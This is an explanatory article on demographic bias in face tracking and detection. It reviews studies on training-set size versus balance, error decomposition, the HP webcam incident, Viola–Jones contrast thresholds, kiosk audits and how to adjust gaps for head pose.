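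The two papers use the same network and baseline, so their results can be compared. Training on all the frames from a fifth of the videos gave 67.1 per cent. Training on a fifth of the frames from every video gave about as good a result as the full dataset, which scored 76.3 per cent. The two smaller training sets contain roughly the same number of frames, so the nine-point difference comes from having five times as many people.

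Some facial movements need training data from far more people than others. With 8,000 videos, the network detected smiles with 80.2 per cent accuracy, but it did little better than chance on raised inner eyebrows, at 52.4 per cent. With all 40,000 videos, its accuracy on the eyebrows rose to 75.5 per cent. Eyebrows were also the weakest region in the SpecTracle results.

Smart Eye's smallest training set had several thousand people, so its results don't show what happens between 9 people and 64. Girard's results cover most of that range, and both sets of results show that adding people helps more than adding frames. Neither study reports accuracy by gender or skin tone.

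Recruiting more people can still help under-represented groups indirectly, because a larger sample is less likely to miss a group altogether. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population and a team recruits at random, a sample of eight people has a 43 per cent chance of including nobody from that group. With 64 people, the chance is about one in 850.

Frame counts can also misrepresent who is in a dataset. Pahl and colleagues combined widely used action unit datasets, which contained 1,070,585 frames of only 526 people. They estimated that 62 per cent of the frames showed Euro-American faces and 11 per cent African-American ones. In one dataset, the number of frames per person ranged from 180 to 47,435. The person with the most frames made up only 0.2 per cent of the people in the combined data but more than 4 per cent of the frames.

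Developers often enlarge a small dataset by adding altered copies of its pictures (data augmentation). Xu, White and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* using RAF-DB, a set of photographs from the internet in which 77.4 per cent of the faces are Caucasian and 7.1 per cent African-American. They cropped, rotated and mirrored the pictures at random and increased their contrast. The copies made the network more accurate overall but did not remove the differences between groups. This is consistent with the number of people mattering most, since altered copies add no new people.

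### Changing the mix: children posing expressions

To isolate the effect of the demographic mix, researchers have to change the size of one group and hold the others constant. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) did this in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, using the Child Affective Facial Expression set (CAFE). CAFE contains photographs of children posing seven expressions: neutral, sadness, happiness, surprise, anger, disgust and fear. Participants reported their own race, and 40 per cent of the training images showed European-American children.

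Fan and colleagues took five children from each of four racial groups and varied the number in a fifth group from zero to ten, one child at a time. The fifth group's ratio to each other group therefore ranged from 0 to 2, with 1 being perfect balance. African-American, East Asian, European-American and Latino children each took a turn as the group that varied. At balance, each group supplied 40 to 50 images, for a total of about 225. For each mix, the researchers retrained a standard image network and tested it on children who were not in the training set.

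They judged the results in two main ways. The first was the F1-score for the group whose numbers varied, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Suppose ten test pictures show a sad child. The network labels eight pictures sad, and six of those labels are right. Its precision is 6/8, or 75 per cent, and its recall is 6/10, or 60 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

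F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

The researchers calculated this for each emotion and averaged the scores, giving more weight to emotions with more pictures.

The second measure was the demographic parity ratio, which compares how often the network gives each label to different groups. If it labels 20 per cent of one group's pictures angry and 10 per cent of another's, the ratio for anger is 0.5. With more than two groups, the ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest. The final figure is the average over the seven emotions, and a value of 1 means that every group receives every label equally often. The measure does not reflect whether the labels are correct.

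As the group's ratio rose from 0 towards 1, its F1-score rose by 27.2 points on average and the parity ratio by 0.157. Both levelled off beyond balance. Most of the gain in F1 came from neutral, sad and fearful faces, while surprise and disgust showed no clear pattern.

Adding the missing group also enlarged the training set, from 20 children to 25 at balance and 30 at a ratio of 2. Every network trained for five passes over its data, so a larger set meant more training steps. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more children of any kind. The levelling off is evidence that this part was small, because going from 25 children to 30 adds almost as much data as going from 20 to 25, and F1 should have kept rising if size were the main cause. Fan and colleagues did not check this directly by adding five more children from groups already in the set. Face recognition researchers have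 studied missing groups with far more people.

The results don't show that balance itself helped. The first five children from a new group probably improve a network's performance more than the next five do, whatever the numbers in the other groups, and that alone would make the curve flatten near a ratio of 1. Repeating the experiment with ten children from each of the other groups would help to separate the two explanations. Balance would be what counts if the curve then flattened at ten children from the new group, and the number of children would be if it flattened at five again.

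The test set had only 222 images. If its mix matched the training set's, about 33 of them showed East Asian children, probably four children in all, with about five pictures per emotion. A score from 33 pictures has a standard error of about nine points even if each picture is independent. A rise of 27 points averaged over four groups is too large to be this kind of noise, but the results for any single group are unreliable, and Fan and colleagues say this about the East Asian scores.

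Small samples distort the parity ratio more, because it depends on the lowest and highest rates, which small samples push apart. On the same assumption about the mix, the five groups have between 26 and 90 test images each. Suppose a network gave each image one of the seven labels at random, regardless of group. By chance alone, the group with the lowest rate would receive a given label about 8 per cent of the time and the group with the highest about 21 per cent, a ratio of around 0.4. A real network's labels follow the children's poses and vary less than that, but in a test this small, a ratio well below 1 is still weak evidence of unequal treatment.

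Fan and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the equalised odds ratio, which does depend on whether the labels are right. It compares groups on how often the network recognises an emotion that is present and how often it reports one that is absent, and takes the worse of the two ratios. The equalised odds ratio rose clearly only when Latino children were the group that varied. For the other three groups it moved at random or fell. More pictures of a group therefore made the network more accurate for that group but did not consistently make its errors more equal across all five.

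### The same design on photographs from the web

Fan and colleagues repeated the experiment on AffectNet, a large set of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. It has no race labels, so they estimated them with the FairFace software, which sorted the faces into seven groups. One run used 50 images from each of the other groups and another used 3,500.

| | CAFE, posed | AffectNet, small | AffectNet, large |
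|---|---|---|---|
| Images from each other group | 40–50 | 50 | 3,500 |
| Training images at balance | About 225 | 350 | 24,500 |
| F1 for the group that varied | Rose 27.2 points | 15.2% on average, no trend | About 55%, no trend |
| Demographic parity ratio | Rose 0.157 | 0.286 on average, no trend | Constant or falling |

The small run provides little evidence about the effect of balance. Its network had an F1 of 15.2 per cent, while guessing at random among seven equally common emotions would score about 14 per cent. The network had therefore learned almost nothing, and no mix of training pictures could have shown an effect. It was trained on more images than the children's network, and probably on more people, since most web photographs show different people while each child supplied about nine pictures. But the web photographs also varied in lighting, pose, background and age, and 350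 were too few to learn from.

The network did learn in the large run, so the lack of a trend there is more interesting. At a ratio of 0, the training set had 21,000 images, none of which the software had labelled as the group being tested. The network was still about as accurate on that group as when the training set had 7,000 images of it. What it learned about expressions from the other six groups seems to have carried over.

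The test could have missed a gain of a few points in F1, though not one of 27 points. If the groups' shares of the 1,484 test images matched their shares of the training images, the test set had about 90 East Asian and 110 African-American faces, enough to measure each group's F1 only to within roughly ten points.

Errors in the race labels could also have hidden an effect, because a training set meant to exclude a group may have included some of its members under another label. Fan and colleagues looked at a small sample and judged the labels accurate for the four groups they varied, but less accurate for South Asian, Southeast Asian and Middle Eastern faces.

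Fan and colleagues suspect the emotion labels more. Only 12 people labelled AffectNet, and most images had a single annotator. Where two annotators labelled the same pictures, they agreed on 50.8 per cent of neutral faces and 79.6 per cent of happy ones. A network trained and tested on such labels can't score much higher than the rate at which annotators agree. Research that Fan and colleagues cite also found that people are less accurate at reading expressions on faces of other races, so the labels may be worse for some groups than for others. More pictures with the same kind of label would not correct that.

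### Why balance can matter more in a small set

The children's set and the large AffectNet set differ in size, but also in the kind of picture and the quality of the labels, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference. There is a theoretical reason to expect it, however. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a model's error on one group depends on the make-up of its training data:

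error for group g ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total number from all groups. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink, and σ², τ² and δ are constants that can differ between groups.

The first term shrinks only with examples from the group itself, the second shrinks with examples from anyone, and the third does not shrink however much data of the same kind is added. A face tracker can learn from anybody's face that opening the jaw moves the chin down, so that knowledge belongs in the second term. How a raised eyebrow changes the shadows on dark skin probably belongs in the first.

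In the invented example below, sample size is the number of people, not frames. I assume that both terms are inversely proportional to the square root of that number (p = q = ½), that σ² and τ² are each 1 mm, and that the floor is 1 mm for everyone.

| People in the group | People in total | Group's own term | Total term | Floor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.58 mm | 0.33 mm | 1 mm | 1.91 mm |
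| 6 | 9 | 0.41 mm | 0.33 mm | 1 mm | 1.74 mm |
| 300 | 900 | 0.058 mm | 0.033 mm | 1 mm | 1.09 mm |
| 600 | 900 | 0.041 mm | 0.033 mm | 1 mm | 1.07 mm |

Both datasets have the same two-to-one imbalance, and in both the error term that depends on a group's own size is 41 per cent larger for the smaller group, because √2 ≈ 1.41. But the error gap between the groups is 0.17 mm in the set of nine people and 0.017 mm in the set of 900, so it is a tenth as large with a hundred times as many people.

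Adding people to the smaller group also helps more when the set is small. If the team with nine people recruits three more from the smaller group, that group's error falls from 1.91 to 1.70 mm. The larger group's error also falls, from 1.74 to 1.70 mm, because the set is larger. If the team with 900 people recruits 300 more from the smaller group, that group's error falls by only 0.02 mm.

The floor could differ between groups, perhaps because the camera captures less detail on some faces. If it were 1.3 mm for the smaller group and 1 mm for the larger one, the gap would be 0.47 mm with nine people and 0.32 mm with 900. Balanced recruiting would remove only the part of the gap that comes from the first term.

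The square root is an assumption. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets, none of them of faces. For pictures of animals and vehicles, the exponents were 0.47 and 0.54, close to a square root. For photographs of skin lesions, grouped by the patient's age, they were 0.20 and 0.13, and most exponents for the other three datasets, of text and records, were lower still. At an exponent of 0.2, a group half the size of another has a term only 15 per cent larger, but the gap between them also closes slowly. A hundredfold increase in people would reduce the gap to 40 per cent of its original size, compared with 10 per cent under a square root.

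The formula also applies only above a minimum group size, which Rolf and colleagues set at between 50 and 2,500 examples depending on the dataset. It doesn't cover a missing group, because its first term becomes infinite when the group size is zero. A group of three people in a nine-person set is well below the sizes at which anyone has checked the formula, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

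Rolf and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed while changing each group's share, which the children's study did not do. With the animal and vehicle pictures, the average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 per cent or more than 80 per cent of the training set. With the skin lesions, it rose when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20 per cent. Away from these extremes, the average error hardly moved, but the errors for the separate groups could change considerably. A team that looks only at the average could therefore choose a very uneven mix without noticing higher errors for one group.

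Even a team that cares only about average error usually does best to over-recruit small groups. If the constants and exponents are the same for all groups, the formula makes each group's best training share proportional to its share of users raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For a group that makes up 10 per cent of users, with p = ½, the best share is about 19 per cent. Over-recruiting helps because a small group's first few examples reduce its error enough to outweigh its small weight in the average.

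A team that can't recruit anyone else can give its existing minority examples more weight in training, though this adds no new people for the network to learn from. Rolf and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on images. Both helped most when a group was very scarce, and neither helped as much as a better mix of data. One of the methods had little effect on two of the three non-image datasets and increased the error on the third.

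Fitting the formula to a pilot set of nine people could not reliably show the best mix for the main recording. Rolf and colleagues simulated this approach on book reviews from two genres, with a pilot of 2,500 reviews from each. Their method reduced the worse group's error more than equal shares or population shares did. But over ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a new set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82 per cent.

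*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) presents evidence that a group's share of the training data makes a large difference in some cases and none in others. It predicts whether the share will matter from how well the groups separate in the network's internal representation of the data. If a network represents smiles on lighter and darker faces in almost the same way, training on one group also helps it recognise smiles in the other, which might explain the flat results on AffectNet. The paper warns that estimates from small samples can be wrong, and that somebody could misuse the idea to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

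### Gaps that more people can't close

Before recruiting, a team would like to know how much of an error gap more data can remove. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) addressed this by splitting the gap into three parts. As a thought experiment, a team could train the same tracker many times, each time on a different random sample of people, and have every version predict the same frame.

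- Variance is the amount by which the versions disagree with their own average prediction.
- Bias is the distance between that average and the best prediction anyone could make from the picture.
- Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible prediction, because the picture doesn't contain enough information.

For squared error, a group's average error is the sum of the three, so the gap between groups 1 and 2 is:

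gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

A difference in variance often comes from having too few examples of one group, and collecting more of them may fix it. A difference in bias means the type of model suits one group better than the other, and the remedy is a more flexible model. A difference in noise calls for better measurements, which for a face tracker could come from an infrared camera or a second viewpoint. The first two terms in Rolf and colleagues' formula behave like variance, while the floor combines noise with the bias that more data can't remove.

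Differences in variance and noise between groups can also cancel out. A tracker might have higher variance for darker-skinned people, because the training set included few of them, and higher noise for people with beards, most of whom were lighter-skinned in that dataset. The average error could then be equal for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people, and a gap would appear if the team fixed only one of the problems.

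Chen and colleagues showed how to estimate the benefit of more data by training a model on samples of increasing size and extending the resulting curve. Their model used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records, the gap between women and men in the false negative rate (the share of high earners classed as low earners) shrank by 40 per cent. The curve suggested that unlimited data would reduce this gap to about 0.04, from 0.06 on the full dataset, but would leave the gap in false positive rates at about 0.08.

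Their other cases also varied. In predicting book ratings, it looked as if enough extra reviews of the less represented gender could eliminate the gap between male and female authors. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, although they made up only 3.4 per cent of the sample and White patients made up 70.8 per cent. A small share of the data doesn't guarantee a high error, because outcomes are easier to predict for some groups than for others.

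Facial expression software shows a similar mixture. Pahl and colleagues ran two action unit detectors on the same faces and found that the direction of the ethnicity gap depended on the detector. If the gap came from the faces themselves, for example from less visible wrinkles, both detectors should have done worse on the same group. The detectors differed in design and training data, so either bias or variance could be responsible. The clearest gap was by age, with the best results for people under 34. *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2015) found that, with few exceptions, gender, ethnicity, head pose and average image brightness made only small differences to automatic coding.

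Chen and colleagues left label errors out of their analysis, a serious omission for face tracking. A tracker trained on an iPhone's values, as SpecTracle was, can learn the phone's mistakes, and recruiting more people from the affected group would only reinforce them.

For small samples, Chen and colleagues recommend retraining on resampled data to see how much a gap between groups changes. A team with nine participants can do part of this without recording anyone new. It can hold out one person, train the tracker on different subsets of the other eight, such as every possible set of six, and measure how much the predictions for the held-out person's frames change. Large changes mean that variance is a big part of that person's error and more people would probably help. If the predictions barely change but are still wrong, the team should look at its cameras, model or labels first.

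## Finding the face and its landmarks: skin tone, lighting and head pose

A tracker has to find a face before it can follow it. In December 2009 two co-workers, Wanda Zamen and Desi Cryer, filmed a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer whose webcam panned and zoomed to keep the user's face centred. According to Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*, they worked in an electronics store. The picture followed Zamen, who is white, as she swayed. It stayed still for Cryer, who is Black, and began to move again when Zamen came back into view. The video had more than 400,000 views when CNN covered it in a story reprinted in The Root's *HP Webcam Racially Profiles, Freezes in Fear*.

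HP replied on its blog on 21 December that its software used standard algorithms that compare brightness between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have difficulty detecting this contrast without enough light from the front. As Ferguson (2009) noted in *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software*, the video doesn't show how many times the two had tried, or whether this one computer was faulty. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, then tested the webcam and found that it needed light from the front and that people with darker skin had to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). Lighting can't be the whole explanation, however, because Zamen and Cryer stood in front of the same computer in the same room.

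### How a contrast test loses a face

HP didn't name its algorithm, but its description fits the method in Viola and Jones's *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). Their detector slides a small square window across a greyscale picture, at 12 sizes. In each window, it adds up the pixel values in one rectangle, which might cover the eyes, and subtracts them from the sum for a neighbouring rectangle, which might cover the upper cheeks. If the cheeks aren't brighter than the eyes by more than a set threshold, that test counts against the window containing a face.

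The invented figures below show how a fixed threshold affects two faces. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the test requires a difference of more than 12. In the backlit case, the camera shortens its exposure to suit a bright background, so it records only a quarter as much light from the face.

| | Cheeks | Eyes | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin, lit from the front | 160 | 100 | 60 | Pass |
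| Darker skin, lit from the front | 60 | 40 | 20 | Pass |
| Lighter skin, backlit | 40 | 25 | 15 | Pass |
| Darker skin, backlit | 15 | 10 | 5 | Fail |

The cheeks are about one and a half times as bright as the eyes on both faces. Darker skin reflects less light, so the same ratio gives a smaller difference in brightness. Poor lighting shrinks that difference further, so it is more easily lost on the darker face.

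Developers can correct for much of this. *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm* (2014) recommends normalising each image first, which means subtracting its average brightness and dividing by the spread of its pixel values. A difference of 5 in a dim picture then counts the same as a difference of 20 in a bright one. But normalising also magnifies the camera's random noise, and an error of two units distorts a difference of 5 far more than a difference of 60. Bright background in the corners of the window also increases the spread, which reduces the normalised contrast within the face. HP didn't say whether its software normalised the pictures.

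The rest of the method compounds small weaknesses. Viola and Jones arranged their tests in 38 stages, and the detector rejects a window as soon as it fails one. This makes the detector fast, since it can discard most of the background after a few sums. If a face has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each stage, and the stages are independent, it passes all 38 about 96 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per stage, that falls to about 68 per cent. The real loss is probably smaller, because the detector examines each face in several overlapping windows.

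The training pictures determine the threshold for each rectangle test. The training procedure chooses the threshold that misclassifies the fewest pictures, then gives more weight to the pictures it got wrong before choosing the next test. If only a few training faces have low contrast, the best threshold overall can still be one that misses them, although the reweighting makes this less likely. The failure could therefore have come from an imbalance in HP's training pictures or from a camera that recorded too little detail on a dark face in poor light. HP never published the training data, and the video isn't enough to tell which it was.

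### The old method in a modern kiosk

Detectors of this type stayed in use for years afterwards. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two camera kiosks that companies were preparing to use for processing travellers. One kiosk, System B, found faces with the free Viola–Jones-type detector in OpenCV, a widely used software library. The other, System A, used a proprietary detector. The researchers asked 624 volunteers to use both and measured the skin lightness of each volunteer's temples with a colour meter.

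System A failed to get a usable picture of two people, and System B failed for 44. System B failed for 17.7 per cent of the darkest-skinned volunteers and for nobody in one of the lighter groups. Cook and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of skin lightness from those of age, glasses, head coverings and other factors. Skin lightness predicted failure better than self-reported race did.

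To find out whether the detector was the cause, the researchers ran three free detectors on the pictures System A had taken. The table gives the share of people whose face each detector missed. The last two columns give the model's estimates for the darkest- and lightest-skinned volunteers, assuming no glasses or head covering.

| Detector | Kiosk pictures | Posed identity photographs | Darkest skin, kiosk | Lightest skin, kiosk |
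|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV, Viola–Jones type | 8.36% | 0.32% | 24.34% | 0.28% |
| Dlib, an older method based on edges | 4.02% | 0.00% | 5.91% | 0.32% |
| Neural network | 0.00% | 0.00% | No misses | No misses |

The estimate of 24.34 per cent has a standard error of 8 points, so the true figure could be well above or below it, but the direction is clear. The neural network found every face in the same pictures, so the kiosk's camera must have recorded enough detail for detection. Poor contrast made detection harder, but only the older methods failed because of it.

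Developers who tested only on pictures like the posed photographs would have seen no gap. In those, people faced the camera in front of a grey background without glasses or hats, and all three detectors found almost everybody.

### Audits of neural detectors

Neural detectors have much smaller gaps than the OpenCV one, and audits disagree about which groups the gaps affect. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022), in *Are Face Detection Models Biased?*, collected 1,200 photographs from the web, drew a rectangle around each of the 1,774 faces by hand, and labelled each face's gender, skin tone (one of six) and other attributes. They tested four pretrained detectors on 200 of the photographs and scored them with the usual half-overlap rule.

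| Detector | Women's faces found | Men's faces found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 85.5% | 72.8% | 12.7 points |
| BlazeFace | 70.9% | 62.1% | 8.8 points |
| DSFD | 99.1% | 93.5% | 5.7 points |
| RetinaFace | 90.6% | 85.8% | 4.8 points |

Mittal and colleagues report each gap as a "disparity", which is a standard deviation. With two groups, it equals half the difference, so their 6.34 for MTCNN corresponds to the 12.7 points in the table. All four detectors found men's faces less often than women's. But the percentages imply a test set of only 117 women's faces and 169 men's, so chance could easily produce the gaps for BlazeFace and RetinaFace.

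Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers found that DSFD and RetinaFace had detected the faces well but had drawn tighter rectangles than the annotators. If a tight rectangle is 70 per cent as wide and 70 per cent as tall as the loose one around it, the overlap is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the face counts as missed. Small faces are especially likely to be affected, and the researchers' example was a picture of small male faces. They concluded that this had severely lowered the men's results.

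Retraining improved the results for both women and men but widened the gap between them. The researchers retrained the last layer of one of MTCNN's networks on their own pictures, first on all 1,000 training images and then on a subset with equal numbers of women and men. Under a stricter rule requiring an overlap of 0.6, the share of women's faces found rose from 70.9 to 94.9 per cent in both cases. The share of men's faces rose from 56.2 to 77.5 per cent with all the images and to 78.1 per cent with the balanced subset. The gap grew from 14.7 points to 17.4 and 16.8 respectively. Such a large improvement from retraining one layer probably came partly from the network learning to draw rectangles as loosely as the annotators had.

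The results for skin tone looked better, but they are close to what chance would produce. The standard deviation across the six skin tones fell from 8.44 points to 6.54 with all the images and to 5.60 with a subset balanced by skin tone. Two-thirds of the total fall came from training on more pictures of the same kind and one-third from balancing them. If the 288 test faces were evenly divided, each skin tone would have 48, and a detector that treated all skin tones alike would still show a standard deviation of about five to seven points. The researchers also found that different detectors favoured different skin tones, which is consistent with chance.

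Head pose made a bigger difference than gender. MTCNN found 65.9 per cent of frontal faces and 36 per cent of profile faces, although there were only about 25 in profile. Mittal and colleagues attribute this gap to WIDER FACE, the 32,203 photographs used to train three of the four detectors, because most of its faces have ordinary poses and lighting. Profile faces also show fewer features, so a detector might do worse on them even if it had trained on equal numbers of frontal and profile faces.

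Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, tested the effect of training data more directly. One person labelled 16,256 faces from WIDER FACE by perceived sex and ethnicity, and 71 per cent were labelled White. The researchers trained the YOLOv5 detector several times, leaving out one group each time. They used the same number of training images and the same test set each time, and the groups' pictures in the test set were about equally difficult. The table shows the percentage of each group's faces that the detector found, averaged over several overlap rules and three training runs.

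| Left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Black faces | 91.1 | 83.5 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Indian faces | 90.8 | 86.5 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

Leaving Asian or Indian faces out of training did not noticeably worsen detection of those groups. The detector evidently learned enough about them from the other faces, as the expression network did with AffectNet's missing groups. But when Black faces were left out, the detector found 83.5 per cent of them, 6.5 percentage points below its rate for White faces. Including even a small number of Black faces in training cut that gap by around half, to between 2.9 and 3.8 points.

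Skin tone alone doesn't explain this pattern well, because the detector found Indian faces as often as any other group's, and many Indian people are darker-skinned than most White people. The effect of skin tone can't be tested with these labels, because Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity over skin tone, reasoning that lighting changes how dark a face looks. They also excluded the blurriest, smallest and most hidden faces, so the gaps could differ in harder pictures.

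The same experiment with sex found a difference in the same direction as Mittal and colleagues did. Trained on both sexes, YOLOv5 found 76.0 per cent of women's faces and 73.0 per cent of men's. Trained without women, it found 74.5 per cent of women's and 73.1 per cent of men's, and without men, 78.8 and 71.1 per cent. Leaving out a sex lowered the detection rate for that sex by one and a half to two points, but the detector found women more often in all three cases. Something about the men's pictures or faces probably makes them harder to find, though the researchers don't identify it.

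*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested detectors on deliberately degraded pictures, which *WIDER-FAIR* excluded. The researchers added 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, to 66,662 photographs at five levels of severity, then ran six commercial and academic detectors on the resulting five million images. Errors were generally more common for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit. The gaps were about as large in the commercial detectors as in the academic ones. The researchers scored each detector against its own output on the undamaged photograph, so the results measure how easily damage disrupts a detection. A person the detector missed in both versions didn't count as an error.

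Other sources report small or inconsistent gaps. Google's *Face Detection*, a public description of one of its detectors, reports differences of under 3 per cent by perceived skin tone, gender presentation and age, and larger effects from face size, orientation and partly hidden faces. A difference of three points can still matter, because a detector that finds 99 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another misses people in the second group four times as often. *FHIBE* reports that models for several tasks tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people in its fair human-centric image dataset, whose participants reported their own skin tone, but that this varied by model and task. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a detector of whole people, not faces, did slightly better on darker-skinned people.

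Few of these audits provide much evidence about the darkest skin. Matias and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the skin tones in widely used face datasets, including ones built to test fairness. None had a substantial share of faces at steps 6 to 10 of the Monk scale. An audit with few such people can report a small average gap between "darker" and "lighter" groups even when the detector fails for people with the darkest skin, as the OpenCV detector did in the kiosk.

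### Landmarks, and how to account for pose

Landmark audits cover only detected faces, so the detector's settings affect their results. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) gives an example from face recognition. Lowering one system's minimum face size from the default reduced the share of images in which it found no face from 22 to 3.3 per cent. Most of the faces missed at the default were small and came from security-camera footage. A researcher who kept the default would have unknowingly excluded most of the difficult images.

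Parte, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction*, examined landmark errors by age, gender and race. They used a statistical method to separate the effects of these attributes from those of visual confounders, properties of the pictures that affect the error and differ between groups in the test data. For example, if most pictures of one group show turned heads, that group's average error will be higher even if the software works equally well for everyone at any given angle.

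Head pose and face resolution affected landmark error far more than any demographic attribute did. After the audit accounted for pose and resolution, the differences by gender and race disappeared, but older people still had significantly higher errors. As with SpecTracle, the smallest difference the audit could have detected depends on the number of people in each group.

Ferre, Valle and colleagues, in *Deconfounding demographic bias estimation in FER*, a poster from the same research group, shows step by step how to account for pose. FER stands for facial expression recognition, and the score is recall, the share of each expression that the network recognises. The researchers trained a network and then did the following:

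1. Divide the test pictures by gender and by head pose, with one bin for heads turned less than 15 degrees and another for the rest.
2. Calculate the recall for each expression within each combination of gender and pose, then average over the expressions.
3. For each gender, average the scores for the two poses, giving each pose equal weight.
4. Subtract the women's average from the men's.

The standardised gap compares the groups as if both had the same mix of poses. Subtracting it from the ordinary gap shows how much the mix of poses contributed.

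The poster's scores show how the mix of head poses in a test set can change the measured gender gap. On frontal faces the network scored 76.60 for men and 69.01 for women, a gap of 7.59 points. On turned faces it scored 68.51 for men and 68.72 for women, a gap of 0.21 points in the women's favour. If 80 per cent of a test set's men and 20 per cent of its women face the camera, the men average about 75.0 and the women 68.8, a gap of 6.2 points. If the shares are reversed, the averages are about 70.1 and 69.0, a gap of 1.2 points, although the network's accuracy at each pose is the same. The standardised gap, which gives the two poses equal weight, is 3.7 points in both cases, (7.59 − 0.21) / 2.

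Ferre and colleagues checked the method on Multi-PIE, a set of pictures with controlled pose and lighting. When men and women had about the same poses, the ordinary gap was 4.51 points and the standardised gap was 4.60. When the researchers deliberately gave the two groups different poses, the ordinary gap rose to 6.39, while the standardised gap stayed close to its original value, at 4.29.

Accounting for pose can widen a gender gap. On Aff-Wild2, a set of uncontrolled images, it increased the gap from 4.23 to 6.25 points, because the mix of poses had offset part of men's advantage. Accounting for brightness reduced the same gap to 3.71. On RAF-DB, where women scored slightly higher, accounting for pose increased their lead from 0.82 to 1.74 points.

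The standardised gap can also hide differences between poses. In the poster's example, 3.7 points is the average of a 7.59-point gap for faces looking at the camera and no gap for turned faces, and few users will experience that average. Someone using a phone usually faces the camera, so the larger gap is the more relevant figure. SpecTracle's cameras see every face almost in profile, so the turned faces are a better guide there, even though the poster's network did a different task. A developer can report the gap at each pose the product will encounter.

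### Why older faces have higher errors

Only age still had an effect in the landmark audit, and other work supports this finding. *Discovering Geometric Biases in 3D Face Reconstruction* (2026) examined 3D face models, which represent any face as a combination of standard shapes. Errors rose with age in nearly all regions of the face. The models smoothed out folds, creases and sagging skin, and software that used them to reconstruct a face from a picture inherited the problem. The samples of most ethnic groups were too small for a similar analysis by ethnicity.

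Health can also affect accuracy among older people. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven landmark methods on frontal pictures of 86 older adults, 42 with dementia and 44 cognitively healthy. They counted a result as successful if the error was below 5 per cent of the face's diagonal. On average, the methods succeeded on 80 per cent of the pictures of healthy people and 64 per cent of the pictures of people with dementia. All seven did worse on the people with dementia, by 8 to 22 percentage points.

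Most pictures in three of the standard training sets show young people and children with happy or neutral expressions, so a lack of suitable training data is an obvious possible cause. Asgarian and colleagues retrained several of the methods on pictures of older adults, both healthy and with dementia, and tested them on people left out of the training data. Results improved for both groups but the gap between them remained, so the imbalance between young and old faces wasn't the only cause. The researchers had recorded the participants lying down and during a physical examination for pain, and the two groups may have moved or grimaced differently. Either difference would be a visual confounder of the kind that Parte and colleagues removed. The study's significance tests also treated eight pictures of each person as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

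### Explaining a gap away, or finding its cause

If a gap between groups disappears when researchers account for pose and image quality, the software may be fair and the test pictures uneven, or the researchers may have found how the software serves one group worse. The right explanation depends on why the groups' pictures differ.

Sometimes groups differ in head pose only because of how the pictures were collected. For example, women in a web dataset may turn their heads more because of the kinds of photographs people post. A driver-monitoring camera films women and men from the same position, so removing the effect of pose gives a better estimate of the accuracy gap between them in the car.

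Skin tone itself affects the picture, because the same room and camera give a darker face less contrast. If researchers compared only pictures with equal facial contrast, they would remove the effect that left Cryer untracked. Their analysis could show no gap even though the webcam would still not follow him. The same problem arises in face recognition when hair covers part of the face.

Head pose can also work this way, depending on where the camera is. In the kiosk test, height was the strongest predictor of whether the Dlib detector missed a face. The estimated failure rate was 0.02 per cent for the shortest volunteers and 22.8 per cent for the tallest. Cook and colleagues don't explain this, but a kiosk's camera probably sees tall people from below or catches only part of their face. Men are taller on average, so a statistical model that includes height can show no effect of sex even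 though the kiosk misses more men's faces.

System B failed for 9.6 per cent of men and 4.8 per cent of women, yet sex dropped out of the model once it included skin lightness, age, glasses and head coverings. Cook and colleagues point out that staff can ask people to take off glasses or, in some situations, a head covering, but nobody can change their skin or age. A sign on the kiosk might be enough to fix a gap caused by glasses, but a gap caused by skin tone needs a different detector or better light.

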